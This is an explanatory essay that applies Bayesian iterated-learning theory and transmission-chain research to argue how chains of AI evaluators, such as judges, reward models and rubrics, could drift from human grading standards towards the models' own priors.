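# Iterated learning and transmission chains as a model of drift in AI evaluators

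## Transmission chains and AI evaluators

A transmission chain is a sequence of participants in which each one receives only what the previous one produced. In the telephone game, for example, each player whispers to the next the sentence she thinks she heard, and the last player's sentence often bears little resemblance to the first. Psychologists have used transmission chains since the 1930s to study how stories, pictures and languages change as people pass them on. A similar chain can form among AI evaluators, which are models that score or compare the outputs of other models, when one evaluator's judgements or written criteria are used to make the next. Theory about idealised learners gives some reason to expect that the standard at the start of such a chain would fade and that the learners' own expectations would replace it. It is much less certain whether AI evaluators behave this way,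 and whether this would move their judgements away from those of the people they stand in for.

### Bartlett's serial reproduction

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett turned the game into an experimental method called serial reproduction, which he published in 1932. As Xu and Griffiths (2010) describe in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, a participant studied a story, a joke or a picture and then reconstructed it from memory for the next participant to study. In one chain, English speakers passed along a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", and many of its supernatural details dropped out or were replaced by things familiar in English culture. In another, participants redrew an Egyptian hieroglyph that looks like an owl, and it became a cat further down the chain.

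In *Experiments on Remembering* (1932, reissued 1995), the chapter that introduces the method, Bartlett argued that a rumour or decorative design changes as it passes from person to person until it reaches a "thoroughly conventionalised form", which varies from group to group. Two groups could therefore start with the same original and end up with quite different versions. On this view, an observer can learn more about the group than about the original from the final version.

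Bartlett's experiments supported the idea but were not conclusive. As Xu and Griffiths point out, stories and pictures are rich in meaning but hard to control. Without a separate measure of what the participants expected, almost any familiar-looking result can be mistaken for an effect of expectation. Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that later psychologists have wrongly credited him with the view that memory always distorts, when he denied only that remembering is largely accurate. So a chain need not distort everything passed along it.

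### Iterated learning and plain copying

Iterated learning is learning from the output of someone who learned the same thing in the same way. The term comes from researchers who began in the late 1990s to simulate how languages change as one set of learners teaches the next. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* describes the usual set-up. The first learners train on random pairings of signals with meanings. They then produce signals that become the training data for a second generation, and so on. Each generation sees only a subset of what the last one could have produced, a limit called the bottleneck.

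In these simulations, the random languages became compositional, with parts of a signal coming to stand for parts of its meaning. A learner who has seen some of a compositional language can work out the rest, but an arbitrary pairing of signal and meaning is lost if it fails to pass through the bottleneck even once. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* reports that the same thing happened in models with quite different assumptions about the learner, and that the size of the bottleneck affected the process.

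None of this would follow if the learners were copying machines that made occasional slips. *Coevolution of Lexical Meaning and Pragmatic Use* draws the contrast with genes, where errors in transmission are infrequent and mostly random. A learner of a language never receives the language itself. She observes behaviour and has to infer the hidden system that most likely produced it, and her inference depends partly on which systems she found plausible to begin with. If everyone in the chain finds the same systems plausible, their errors lean the same way. (Biologists use "drift" for random change. Evaluator drift, by contrast, means a directed change, over generations, in the standard that evaluators apply.)

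A small example shows how the leaning arises. A chess club meets on Thursday four weeks out of five and on Tuesday in the remaining week. A member phones to learn the day of the next meeting, but the line is so bad that he mishears either day as the other 30% of the time. His prior, the probabilities he assigns to the hypotheses before he has any data, is 80% for Thursday and 20% for Tuesday. He hears "Tuesday". The likelihood is the probability of hearing that word under each hypothesis, which is 70% if the caller said Tuesday and 30% if she said Thursday. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for Tuesday and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for Thursday. Rescaling these products to add up to one gives the posterior, the probabilities he should hold after the call. Thursday is still more likely, at about 63% to Tuesday's 37%, even though he heard "Tuesday".

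He then calls the next member and announces a day, chosen at random in proportion to his posterior. A member who hears "Tuesday" announces "Thursday" 63% of the time, while one who hears "Thursday" announces "Tuesday" only about 10% of the time. The telephone line is equally likely to change either day into the other, so members who simply repeated what they heard would, after enough calls, announce each day half the time. Members who reason about what they hear push the message towards Thursday, even when the first caller truthfully said Tuesday.

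Each member of this chain has reasoned sensibly. Xu and Griffiths stress that a bias of this kind makes a single reconstruction more accurate on average, because it adds real knowledge of the world to a noisy signal. The chain drifts because each member applies the same prior to a message that the prior has already shaped. If learners share a prior and choose in proportion to their posterior, the chain converges to the prior whatever the first message was. The club members would therefore eventually announce Tuesday in one call out of five.

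### What an AI evaluator is

Some AI evaluators are prompted judges, which are general-purpose language models given an output and instructions for grading it. For example, a prompt in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) gives the judge a query, a report and a single written criterion. The judge must rate how well the report matches that criterion with a whole number from 1 to 10, and must not use any other criteria.

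A rubric is a set of written criteria for an evaluator, and many rubrics are now checklists. In the experiments in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), the judge answers Yes or No to each item, and an output passes only if every answer is Yes.

A reward model stores its standard for judging outputs in its weights. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, outlines the usual procedure. Developers collect comparisons between pairs of outputs, train a model to predict which output people prefer, and then train a second model to produce outputs that the first one scores highly. In some variants, a language model supplies the critiques or comparisons, guided by principles that people wrote. This saves some human labour, though Ulurmak and Kurban add that human choices remain in the process.

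Judges with rubrics can also supply rewards. This matters for chains because an evaluator used in training influences the model it trains, and developers may later use that model as a judge. Developers are pushed to use models for this work largely because human evaluation is expensive and there is a great deal of output to evaluate.

### Recursive reward modelling

People also cannot judge some outputs well, however much they spend. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) mentions machine code, corporate networks, folded proteins and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, whose effects show only later. For such tasks it proposes recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate stronger systems. Developers first train an agent, A₁, with a reward model that learns from a user's feedback. At each later step *k*, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the user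 evaluate the outcomes used to train the next agent, Aₖ.

Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To reward it properly, the user would have to read every novel in full. Assistants could help by summarising the plot, checking the spelling, tracing character development and assessing the flow of the prose. Developers would train these assistants by reward modelling too. The scheme works only if evaluation is easier than production and each assistant has a simpler and narrower task than the agent it helps to judge. Together, the assistants must also cover every aspect of the outcome, because the agent might change any neglected aspect in arbitrary ways.

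As *k* grows, the user leaves more of the details of evaluation to the automated systems. Leike and colleagues call it an open question whether errors accumulate. One agent's mistakes might cause larger mistakes in the next, or designers might be able to reduce the errors, for instance with ensembles of agents or agents that look for mistakes. If the errors stay bounded, the case for trusting the last agent resembles a proof by induction, in which trust in each agent rests on trust in the one before it.

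This is not strictly a transmission chain, because the user gives feedback at every step and successive agents learn different tasks. The feedback acts as an anchor, since it brings in evidence about human criteria from outside the chain. But the scheme becomes more like a transmission chain as the user contributes less. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, summarizes the same idea in a form that is closer to one. In its summary, the trained agents themselves provide the feedback for their successors, and it describes only the first agent as learning from purely human feedback. Both versions go by the same name, but the theory of iterated learning gives much more cause for concern about the version with a person only at the first step.

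### How one evaluator shapes the next

The most direct channel is the use of one evaluator's verdicts as training data for another. *RubricReviewer* (2026), a system for reviewing papers, contains a small instance. Its developers extracted criteria from human reviews and trained a model called Aligner to follow them. The human reviews covered only the criteria that reviewers had happened to raise. For the others, the developers used the trained Aligner's output as "pseudo-golden" reviews when they built the training data for the final assessment, so part of that stage learns from a model's reviews instead of human ones. This channel is the closest to the simulations of language, because the successor sees a finite sample of behaviour and has to infer the standard behind it.

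An evaluator can also pass on its weights, without a sample of verdicts in between. Leike and colleagues allow for this, since the agents in their scheme may share parameters or even be copies of a single agent. The successor starts with its predecessor's tendencies, and further training moves it from there. In Bayesian terms, it inherits its predecessor's prior as well, whereas a model that learns from another's verdicts brings its own prior to them.

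Evaluators can also write down the criteria for judging answers. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) prompts a model to take on roles, such as a linguist or a practising AI researcher, and to write yes-or-no criteria in each role for judging answers to a query. The sets are then merged into one using another prompt. *MetaRubric* (2026) lets a model propose revisions to a rubric during training. A separate check compares each proposal with the original rubric and rejects wording that weakens a requirement or introduces a new target.

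Rubrics can transmit a good deal of drift. Asgari and colleagues found that changing the rubric, with the judge and the graded outputs held fixed, moved the share of correct outputs that passed from 2% to 100%, while changing the judge moved it by a few points. They also found that a model asked to review a rubric without human labels shifts it towards the model's own standard. People can read a rubric and notice changes to it, but a shift in a reward model's weights is far harder to spot.

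These channels can operate together, and blocking one doesn't block the others. For example, a team might give every new evaluator the same human-written rubric but still train it on its predecessor's verdicts about how that rubric applies.

### Generations, levels and the question of direction

Errors can also build up inside a single evaluation. Suppose that one model grades an essay, a second grades the grading, and a third reviews the second. A mistake by the first model may survive the later reviews or be made worse by them. But none of the models learns from the process, so each would apply the same standard to another essay. Drift over generations occurs only if something from one evaluation is used to make a later evaluator. In recursive reward modelling, assistants contribute to an evaluation at several levels, and the result trains the next agent. It therefore involves both processes,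 and a failure alone would not show which one caused it.

A chain of evaluators that learn from one another raises three questions: whether the standard moves, in which direction, and whether that direction leads away from human criteria, meaning the standard expressed in the judgements of the people the evaluators stand in for. Evidence on one does not answer the others. A standard might vary from generation to generation with no overall direction. It might also move steadily towards the models' defaults without doing harm, if those defaults are close to what people want. If one person hurriedly wrote an eccentric rubric at the start, this movement could even be an improvement.

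Comparing the last evaluator with the first rubric is therefore a poor test. Human criteria are not quite fixed either. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier work on the tool EvalGen, which found that users' criteria shifted while they were grading. Answering the question requires people's judgements of the same outputs that the evaluators score, with those judgements kept out of the chain's training data.

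Ulurmak and Kurban call the feared outcome "meta-evaluation drift". They write that evaluation of models by models "can become internally consistent while diverging from human or task-grounded judgment". In a hierarchy of judges with no human anchor, a systematic preference, such as one for fluency over accuracy, could grow stronger rather than being corrected.

This claim is phrased more confidently than its support warrants. Ulurmak and Kurban cite surveys of model judges, work on how judgements vary with prompts, rubrics and languages, and a benchmark for long outputs. They also cite a theoretical paper by Dorner and colleagues, who caution that a model judge does not automatically overcome the limits of finite data and imperfect proxy scores. They describe no experiment in which evaluators learned from one another over generations, and they give no citation for the sentence about hierarchies.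 That sentence is about levels of evaluation, where one model evaluates another and a third evaluates the evaluation, rather than about generations. Meta-evaluation drift over generations is a reasonable conjecture, but it still needs a chain experiment to support it.

Half of the conjecture, that AI evaluators will agree with one another and be wrong, hardly depends on a chain. In their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban review evidence that model judges favour answers in certain positions, longer answers, answers with headings and bullet points, and answers from related models. Judges with the same biases will tend to make the same mistakes, whether or not they learn from one another. It is harder to predict which way a chain of them would drift. Ulurmak and Kurban note that some recent models penalise filler where older ones rewarded length, and that this correction is uneven across model families.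 The default towards which evaluators would drift may therefore change with each new release. In either case, agreement among model judges does not validate them, and developers should check judges against human or task-grounded criteria, as the survey recommends.

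## Why a chain of Bayesian learners ends at its prior

The chess club example illustrates a general result. *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2005) proves that a chain of Bayesian learners settles on the prior they share, for any set of hypotheses and any amount of data, as long as the chain meets some conditions. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) extends the analysis. Both papers are about how languages change, but the proof doesn't depend on that, so it applies equally to evaluators that work out a grading standard from their predecessor's verdicts.

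### Two standards for grading reports

Suppose a line of evaluators grades short reports, and each evaluator follows one of two standards. Under standard H, the human one, accurate reports pass. Under standard M, accurate reports pass only if they also give the reader advice. The standards differ only on accurate reports without advice, so all the labels in this example are for such reports. Evaluators sometimes make mistakes, so an H evaluator passes such a report with probability 0.9 and an M evaluator with probability 0.1.

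Each new evaluator sees two labels from its predecessor, infers a standard from them, and labels two new reports for its successor. All the evaluators have the same prior, 0.2 for H and 0.8 for M. These invented numbers represent the worrying case, in which the models' default differs from what people want.

The calculation is the one from the chess club, known as Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

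Here h is a hypothesis (a standard) and d is the data (two labels). P(h) is the prior, P(d | h) is the likelihood and P(h | d) is the posterior. P(d) is the probability of the data averaged over all hypotheses, weighted by their priors.

Two passes have a likelihood of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under H and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 under M. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.162 and 0.008, so the posterior for H is 0.162 / 0.170, or 0.953. After two fails, the posterior for H is 0.003. One pass and one fail are equally probable under both standards, so an evaluator that sees this pair keeps its prior of 0.2.

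The evaluator is a sampler, which means it picks a standard at random in proportion to the posterior. A chain can end elsewhere if its learners are maximisers, which always pick the most probable hypothesis, or if they have different priors. The evaluator need not calculate any of this explicitly. Griffiths and Kalish recommend treating the prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need to adopt a hypothesis. The prior then covers everything that makes a hypothesis easy or hard to reach, including memory limits, general biases of the learning algorithm and experience from elsewhere.

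### From one generation to the next

An evaluator never sees its predecessor's standard, only some labels that the standard happened to produce. To find the probability that it adopts hₙ when its predecessor held hₙ₋₁, one has to sum over all the data that the predecessor might have produced:

P(hₙ | hₙ₋₁) = Σ_d P(hₙ | d) P(d | hₙ₋₁)

An H evaluator produces two passes 81% of the time, a mixed pair 18% of the time and two fails 1% of the time. The probability that its successor also adopts H is therefore 0.81 × 0.953 + 0.18 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.003 = 0.808. If the evaluator holds M instead, the 81% and 1% swap, and the probability that its successor adopts H is 0.01 × 0.953 + 0.18 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.003 = 0.048.

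So one handover loses the human standard about 19% of the time and recovers it about 5% of the time. Three quarters of the losses follow a mixed pair of labels, which gives the successor no evidence either way, so it falls back on a prior that favours M.

These two probabilities describe the whole process because it is a Markov chain, meaning that each evaluator's standard depends on the past only through its immediate predecessor. If the first evaluator certainly holds H, the probability of H is 0.81 after one generation, 0.66 after two, 0.55 after three and 0.25 after ten, and it approaches 0.20 as the chain continues. The first evaluator passes 90% of accurate reports without advice. The evaluator ten generations later passes about 30% on average, and this average approaches 26%.

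### The proof

A stationary distribution is a set of probabilities for the possible states that one more generation leaves unchanged. To see that the prior is one, suppose that evaluator n − 1 holds each standard with exactly its prior probability. The probability that it produces data d is then

Σ_h P(d | h) P(h) = P(d)

This is the same P(d) that stands at the bottom of Bayes' rule. The probability that evaluator n adopts some particular h is therefore

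Σ_d P(h | d) P(d) = Σ_d P(d | h) P(h) = P(h) Σ_d P(d | h) = P(h)

The first step expands P(h | d) using Bayes' rule, whose denominator cancels the P(d) next to it. The last step works because the probabilities of all possible data under any one hypothesis add up to one. The argument holds for any number of hypotheses, whatever they are about, and any number of labels passed between generations.

When predecessors hold the two standards in the prior proportions, the prior correctly describes where the labels come from, so the posteriors are right on average. Of the successors that see two passes, 95.3% adopt H, which matches the share of such pairs that came from H evaluators. Some successors still get their predecessor's standard wrong, but the mistakes in the two directions balance. Out of 1,000 chains with 200 at H and 800 at M, about 38 move from H to M in the next generation and about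 38 move from M to H. If all 1,000 start at H instead, 192 move to M in the first generation and none can move back. More chains continue to move to M than to H, by a shrinking margin, until only 200 are left at H.

Griffiths and Kalish also prove that, in the limit, learners produce data as if each had drawn a hypothesis from the prior and ignored its predecessor. This holds even for learners that average their predictions over all hypotheses instead of committing to one. That is useful here because a language model may never select a single standard.

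### When the chain converges

So far the proof shows that a chain stays at the prior once it gets there. To reach the prior from elsewhere, the chain must be ergodic. With a finite number of hypotheses, this means that the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other in some number of steps, and that its returns to a hypothesis aren't limited to fixed intervals. Samplers meet the second condition because a sampler always has some chance of picking the hypothesis that produced its data.

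The other requirement fails if the evaluators in the example make no mistakes. An H evaluator would then always pass these reports and an M evaluator never would, so a single label would reveal the predecessor's standard with certainty and every successor would adopt it. Each standard would be what Griffiths and Kalish call a sink, a state that a chain can enter but never leave. The last evaluator would hold the same standard as the first, and the prior would make no difference after the first generation. The drift therefore depends on some ambiguity in the labels, either because evaluators make mistakes or because some labels don't bear on the difference between the standards.

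Griffiths and Kalish also list their assumptions. All learners use the same procedures for learning and producing data, which for Bayesian learners implies the same prior. Each learner receives data only from the previous generation. Each also uses the correct probability of any given data under each hypothesis. In the example, this means that a successor uses its predecessor's true error rate of 10%. This last assumption is a strong one for evaluators, since a model trained on another model's labels may have no good estimate of how noisy they are.

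### The link to Gibbs sampling

Statisticians had been running the same process on computers for years, but for a different purpose. They use it, as Gibbs sampling, when a probability distribution over several variables is too complicated to draw from directly. The procedure starts from arbitrary values, draws a new value for the first variable given the current values of the others, does the same for the second, and keeps cycling through the variables. After enough cycles, the values behave like draws from the full distribution.

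Griffiths and Kalish point out that iterated learning is a form of Gibbs sampling when each learner samples a hypothesis from its posterior. The two variables are a hypothesis h and some data d, with joint distribution P(d, h) = P(d | h) P(h). Each learner draws a hypothesis given the data it receives, then draws new data given that hypothesis for the next learner. This is one cycle of the Gibbs sampler, so the distribution of hypotheses converges to the prior, P(h), as the chain continues.

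By some standard measures, the distance between a Gibbs sampler's distribution and its target shrinks geometrically, or by at least some fixed proportion per cycle. Because of the link between the two, the same is true of a chain's distance from the prior. With two labels per generation, each generation of evaluators removes 24% of the remaining distance, so the probability of H falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

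If a chain ends up reflecting its learners' prior, an experimenter can also measure that prior by running a chain and observing where it ends. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) notes that psychologists have often used iterated learning to elicit people's priors, and that researchers have since used it to elicit language models' priors, for instance about proportions and everyday quantities. The method relies on the theorem's assumptions, so if the learners aren't samplers with a shared prior, the chain may not end at their prior.

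### One chain and many chains

The theorem is about probabilities. In a single chain, the evaluator at each generation holds either H or M, and the chain switches between them indefinitely, spending 20% of its time at H in the long run. With two labels per generation, the chain keeps H for about five generations on average each time it adopts it, compared with about 21 for M.

In *Model 16*, a tutorial on Bayesian iterated learning with code, the prior's effect is visible across many chains but not in a single run. The learners hear ten sentences, each in one of two word orders, and infer how common each order is. They have a flat prior, meaning that they consider every proportion equally likely before hearing any sentences. In one chain of 20 learners, the number of sentences with the first word order went 8, 9, 5, 7, 3, 2, 7, 2, 5, 0, and it was still fluctuating at the end. When the same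 program ran 10,000 chains, all starting from five sentences out of ten, every count from 0 to 10 became about equally probable within a few generations, as a flat prior implies.

Griffiths and Kalish describe the long-run behaviour of a chain of language learners as a random walk through the prior. The 2007 paper shows that the result also holds for populations. When each learner in a very large population learns from a randomly chosen member of the population as it was a moment earlier, the share of the population with a given hypothesis converges to that hypothesis's prior probability.

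A developer therefore can't test the theory by running one chain of evaluators for 50 generations. Finding the human standard intact wouldn't refute it, since under the theory that outcome has a probability of about one in five. Finding M wouldn't confirm it either, because an unlucky pair of labels can produce M in any single handover. Testing the prediction takes many chains from the same start, or one chain followed for a very long time, and preferably some chains that start from M. Under the theory, those chains should move towards H, though not very far.

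### What the bottleneck does

It's natural to suppose that a successor with more labels would stay closer to its predecessor, and so that a chain with a wide bottleneck would end up closer to where it started. The first part is right and the second is wrong. The two transition probabilities in the example have a common factor, which measures how much the data from the two standards overlap:

S = Σ_d P(d | H) P(d | M) / P(d)

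S is 1 if both standards produce the same data with the same probabilities, and 0 if no data could come from both. The probability of moving from H to M is 0.8 × S, and the probability of moving from M to H is 0.2 × S. With two labels, S is 0.24, so these probabilities are 0.192 and 0.048, as found earlier.

In a chain with two states, the long-run share of H is the probability of moving to H divided by the sum of the probabilities of moving in each direction. That is 0.2S / (0.2S + 0.8S), and S cancels to leave 0.2. More labels make S smaller, so moves in both directions become rarer by the same proportion. S controls how quickly the chain approaches the prior, because each generation multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − S. Griffiths and Kalish find the same cancellation in a worked example with two languages. The table gives the figures for chains of evaluators that begin at H.

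| Labels per generation | Probability that H is kept | Probability that H is regained from M | Generations for the distance from the prior to halve | Probability of H after ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.626 | 0.094 | 1.1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.808 | 0.048 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.894 | 0.027 | 4.9 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.967 | 0.008 | 17 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.0005 | about 290 | 0.98 |

All five chains have the same limit of 0.20, but the last would take thousands of generations to get close. Developers often train evaluators on far more than ten labels, so the table might seem to show that drift is not a concern for any chain of realistic length.

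That conclusion is premature, because every label in the table concerns a report on which the standards disagree. Suppose instead that evaluators never make mistakes and pass on ten labels per generation, but that H and M disagree only on accurate reports that give no advice, which make up one report in ten. There is then a 35% chance that none of the ten labels distinguishes H from M, in which case the successor falls back on its prior. The distance from the prior halves every 1.6 generations, faster than with two error-prone labels on disputed reports. The width of the bottleneck therefore depends on how many labels distinguish the standards the successor is choosing between, and a large training set can contain very few of those. If two standards differ only in rare cases, a chain can quickly lose one of them while its members still agree on nearly every report.

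Griffiths and Kalish tested the role of the bottleneck in a larger simulation, with languages that assign one of four signals to each of four meanings. There are 256 ways to do this arbitrarily and four ways to do it compositionally. When the prior gave the compositional languages half of the probability, they appeared half the time over 10,000 generations, whether learners saw one, three or ten examples. When the prior gave them 1%, they rarely appeared. With ten examples, some languages lasted for hundreds of generations, but the overall proportions still matched the prior.

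This complicates the explanation from the early simulations, in which compositional languages came to dominate because they could get through the bottleneck. For samplers, a tight bottleneck makes a favoured language more stable relative to the others, but it isn't needed for that language to emerge, and it can't make an unfavoured one common. Griffiths and Kalish conclude that iterated learning is only the mechanism, and that researchers should study the assumptions built into the learners. If the theorem holds even roughly for evaluators, their defaults are a better guide to where a long chain will end up than the details of how each generation trains the next.

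The cancellation assumes that every handover leaves some chance of error, but if each generation sees more data than the last, that chance can shrink fast enough to keep the chain from reaching its prior. If the first handover in the example uses two labels, the second three, the third four and so on, the probability of H levels off at about 0.65 instead of reaching 0.20. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) proves a related result for Bayesian learners that estimate a linear relationship from noisy examples. With a suitable sequence of sample sizes, the average estimate stays as close as one likes to the first learner's, with high probability. However, later generations may need far more data than earlier ones to learn the same thing.

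Real standards also have more than one feature that can drift. *Analyzing the rate at which languages lose the influence of a common ancestor* (2014) calculates how many generations a chain takes to lose the influence of its starting language when a language consists of n yes-or-no parameters. The number is on the order of n log n, and it generally increases as the model becomes more realistic. If a rubric with n yes-or-no items behaved like such a language, going from 10 items to 20 would multiply the number of generations by about 2.6.

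### Why the first evaluator's human data leave no trace

Suppose that people supplied the training data for the first evaluator, and that each later one learned only from its predecessor's labels. In this model, even a very large and careful set of human labels can't stop the chain from drifting. At most, the labels make the first evaluator certain to hold H, which every row of the table already assumes. If a thousand labels were enough for that certainty, a million would give the same figures.

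With two labels per generation, a chain that begins at H and one that begins at M initially differ by 1 in the probability of H. This difference falls to 0.76 after one generation, 0.06 after ten and 0.004 after twenty. The human data can affect later evaluators only through the first evaluator's standard, so this difference is the most that the data can still contribute. It approaches zero as the chain gets longer, so no one could tell from a distant evaluator whether people had trained the first one well, badly or not at all.

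Griffiths and Kalish attribute this to how often each influence enters the chain. The first learner's data enter once, while the prior acts in every generation. If a single evaluator received as many labels as the whole chain produced, all from the same H evaluator, its prior would count once and the evidence would overwhelm it. Fresh human labels in later generations would also change the outcome, because human criteria would then influence the chain repeatedly too.

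The argument also assumes that the human data reach later evaluators only through labels. An evaluator that inherits its predecessor's weights may keep some of what the first evaluator learned, and the prior then changes between generations. Or the later evaluators may all start from a base model trained on similar human judgements. The prior then includes those judgements, and the chain would tend to restore them if they were lost.

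## How the end point changes when the assumptions change

The proof that a chain ends at its prior assumes that every learner samples from its posterior, learns from a single predecessor, shares a prior with the rest of the chain and knows how noisy its data are. AI evaluators are unlikely to satisfy all four conditions. When a condition fails, the prior usually still affects the end point but no longer determines it alone. The human standard can then end up far rarer or far more common than the prior implies.

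### Samplers and maximisers

Maximisers always pick the most probable standard. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) showed in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases when the learners are maximisers. Maximising can therefore make a chain less safe in the long run, even though, as Griffiths and Kalish note, it gives each learner the best chance of recovering the hypothesis that produced its data.

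In the example with two grading standards, with two labels and a prior of 0.2 for H, a maximiser adopts H after two passes and M otherwise. An H evaluator produces two passes 81% of the time, so its successor switches to M the other 19% of the time. An M evaluator produces two passes only 1% of the time. The long-run share of H is therefore 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.19) = 0.05, compared with 0.20 for samplers. The chain keeps H for about five generations each time it adopts it, and M for about a hundred.

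The long-run share of H is 0.05 for any prior on H between about 0.012 and 0.5. In that range, two passes are enough to outweigh the prior, and a mixed pair goes to M. Evaluators that favour M by 51 to 49 therefore end up in the same place as evaluators that favour it by 98 to 2. Just above 0.5, mixed pairs go to H instead, and the long-run share of H jumps to 0.95.

| Prior on H | Samplers, any number of labels | Maximisers, one label | Maximisers, two labels | Maximisers, three labels |
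|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

With one label or three, there is always a majority of passes or fails, and the maximiser follows that majority unless the prior is strong. A weaker prior therefore has no effect, and the values are 0.50 because both standards have the same error rate and neither has an advantage. With two labels there can be a tie, and the prior breaks every tie in the same direction.

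The table makes maximisers look less worrying than they are because, like the earlier one for samplers, it covers only disputed reports. Griffiths and Kalish worked out the one-label case when some labels are uninformative. If both standards give the same verdict on a share s of reports, and evaluators err with probability ε, the long-run share of the less favoured standard is

(1 − s)ε / (s + 2(1 − s)ε)

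as long as ε is smaller than that standard's prior. The prior itself doesn't appear in the formula. If the standards disagree on one report in ten and evaluators err 10% of the time, H ends at about 0.01. With ten labels per generation instead of one, it ends at about 0.09. So for maximisers, unlike samplers, the width of the bottleneck changes where the chain ends as well as how fast it gets there.

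If the evaluators make no mistakes, H is even less likely to survive in a chain of maximisers. Ten labels contain no disputed report 35% of the time, and a maximiser then adopts M. An M evaluator never produces a label that points to H, so the chain can't return to H. The probability that maximisers still hold H is only 0.014 after ten generations, and they eventually lose it. Samplers would still settle at 0.20 under the same assumption.

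An earlier conference paper with the same title, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths's *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, found the same pattern with many more hypotheses. Its languages assigned each of four meanings to one of four classes, and a language was fully regular if all its meanings shared a class. The prior made any particular regular language only 1.7 times as probable as any particular language that put each meaning in a different class. The four fully regular languages had a combined prior probability of about 2%, but in chains of maximisers they made up about 58% of the long-run distribution with ten examples per generation and about 84% with three. This outcome depended mainly on how the prior ranked the languages, and the strength of the preference often made no difference.

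When Dowman and colleagues made some meanings more common than others, the common ones kept irregular forms more often, because learners had more chances to observe them. If evaluators behave similarly, an unusual human ruling on a common kind of report could survive while equally deliberate rulings on rare kinds disappear.

This also limits what one can infer from the end of a chain. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* points out that a weak learning bias may be enough to make a feature of language nearly universal. Similarly, if every late evaluator in a chain demanded advice, that would not show that the underlying model strongly preferred advice at the start.

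Some AI evaluators are probably closer to maximisers and others to samplers. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, can be interpreted as a form of maximising. This suggests that a reward model trained on its predecessor's verdicts is closer to a maximiser. A prompted judge that reads some of its predecessor's verdicts and draws its answers at random from its own probabilities could be closer to a sampler, although experiments with language models have had mixed results.

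### Misjudging the predecessor

Samplers can exaggerate their prior too, if they misjudge how informative their data are. *When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of twelve jurors taking a straw poll on a notepad, where each can make out the previous juror's vote from the indentations in the paper. All of them heard the same evidence at trial, and each gives the plaintiff's case a probability of 0.6. The previous vote adds nothing to that evidence, but the jurors treat it as new information. In the worked calculation, they assume it is right about 90% of the time.

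A juror who reads a vote for the plaintiff has a 0.069 probability of voting for the defendant, while one who reads a vote for the defendant has a 0.142 probability of voting for the plaintiff. The long-run share of votes for the plaintiff is 0.142 / (0.142 + 0.069), or 67%, even though no juror started above 60%. Navarro and colleagues describe this as counting the evidence twice.

The end point can also shift when evaluators misjudge their predecessor's error rate. In the two-label chain of samplers, the true rate is 10%. If every successor believes it is 30%, each gives the labels too little weight, and H settles at 0.13 instead of 0.20. If they believe it is 1%, H settles at 0.23. These shifts are modest compared with the effect of maximising. But evaluators are unlikely to estimate the error rate exactly, and a developer who warns each new evaluator that earlier labels are unreliable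 may move the end point closer to the default.

### Several teachers

Developers may combine the verdicts of several judges to train the next one. Griffiths and Kalish's result for large populations doesn't cover this, because it assumes that each learner gets all its data from one randomly chosen member of the population. In *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, Smith (2009) instead simulated an infinitely large population with two grammars, in which each learner was a sampler and each sentence it heard could come from a different speaker.

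With a prior of 0.6 for the first grammar, three sentences per learner and a 5% error rate, the population no longer settled at 60%. The first grammar's share rose to 98% if more than about 44.65% of speakers used it at the start, and the second grammar took over if fewer did. When both grammars started out equally common, lowering the prior from 0.6 to 0.51 still left the first at about 98%. More data increased the winner's share, which is the reverse of what happens in a chain of maximisers.

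This happens because the learners assume that all their sentences come from one grammar. Suppose an evaluator sees four passes and one fail on disputed reports. If one predecessor produced all five labels, the pattern is 729 times as likely under H as under M, so the evaluator is almost certain to adopt H. But the labels might equally have come from a population in which a fair number of evaluators hold M, a possibility the evaluator's assumption excludes. Learners therefore adopt the majority standard more often than it appears in the labels, and the majority grows.

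Learning from several members of the previous generation can help or hurt the human standard. Suppose that each label in the grading example comes from a randomly chosen member of a very large previous generation, and that the prior on H is still 0.2. With two labels per evaluator, the share of evaluators using H settles at about 8%, well below the prior, whatever the starting share. With five labels, the result depends on the starting share. If all the evaluators start at H, about 90% stay there indefinitely, but if fewer than about 79% start at H, the share falls to about 1%. Human criteria could therefore survive against the models' default without fresh human data if nearly all the first evaluators hold them. In a small population, chance would eventually push the share of H below the threshold.

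Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, found that just two samplers per generation were enough to stop the chain from matching the prior. Their explanation is that when two teachers hold different hypotheses, the pooled data follow a mixture that none of the learners' hypotheses describes. The chain stayed close to the prior only when the priors were weak and the hypotheses predicted similar data.

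In these simulations, by contrast, maximisers with the same prior all drew the same conclusion from the same data, except when there was a tie. A generation of several was therefore equivalent to one maximiser that passed on more data. A panel of identical reward models trained on identical labels would likewise give the next evaluator more labels but no independent judgements.

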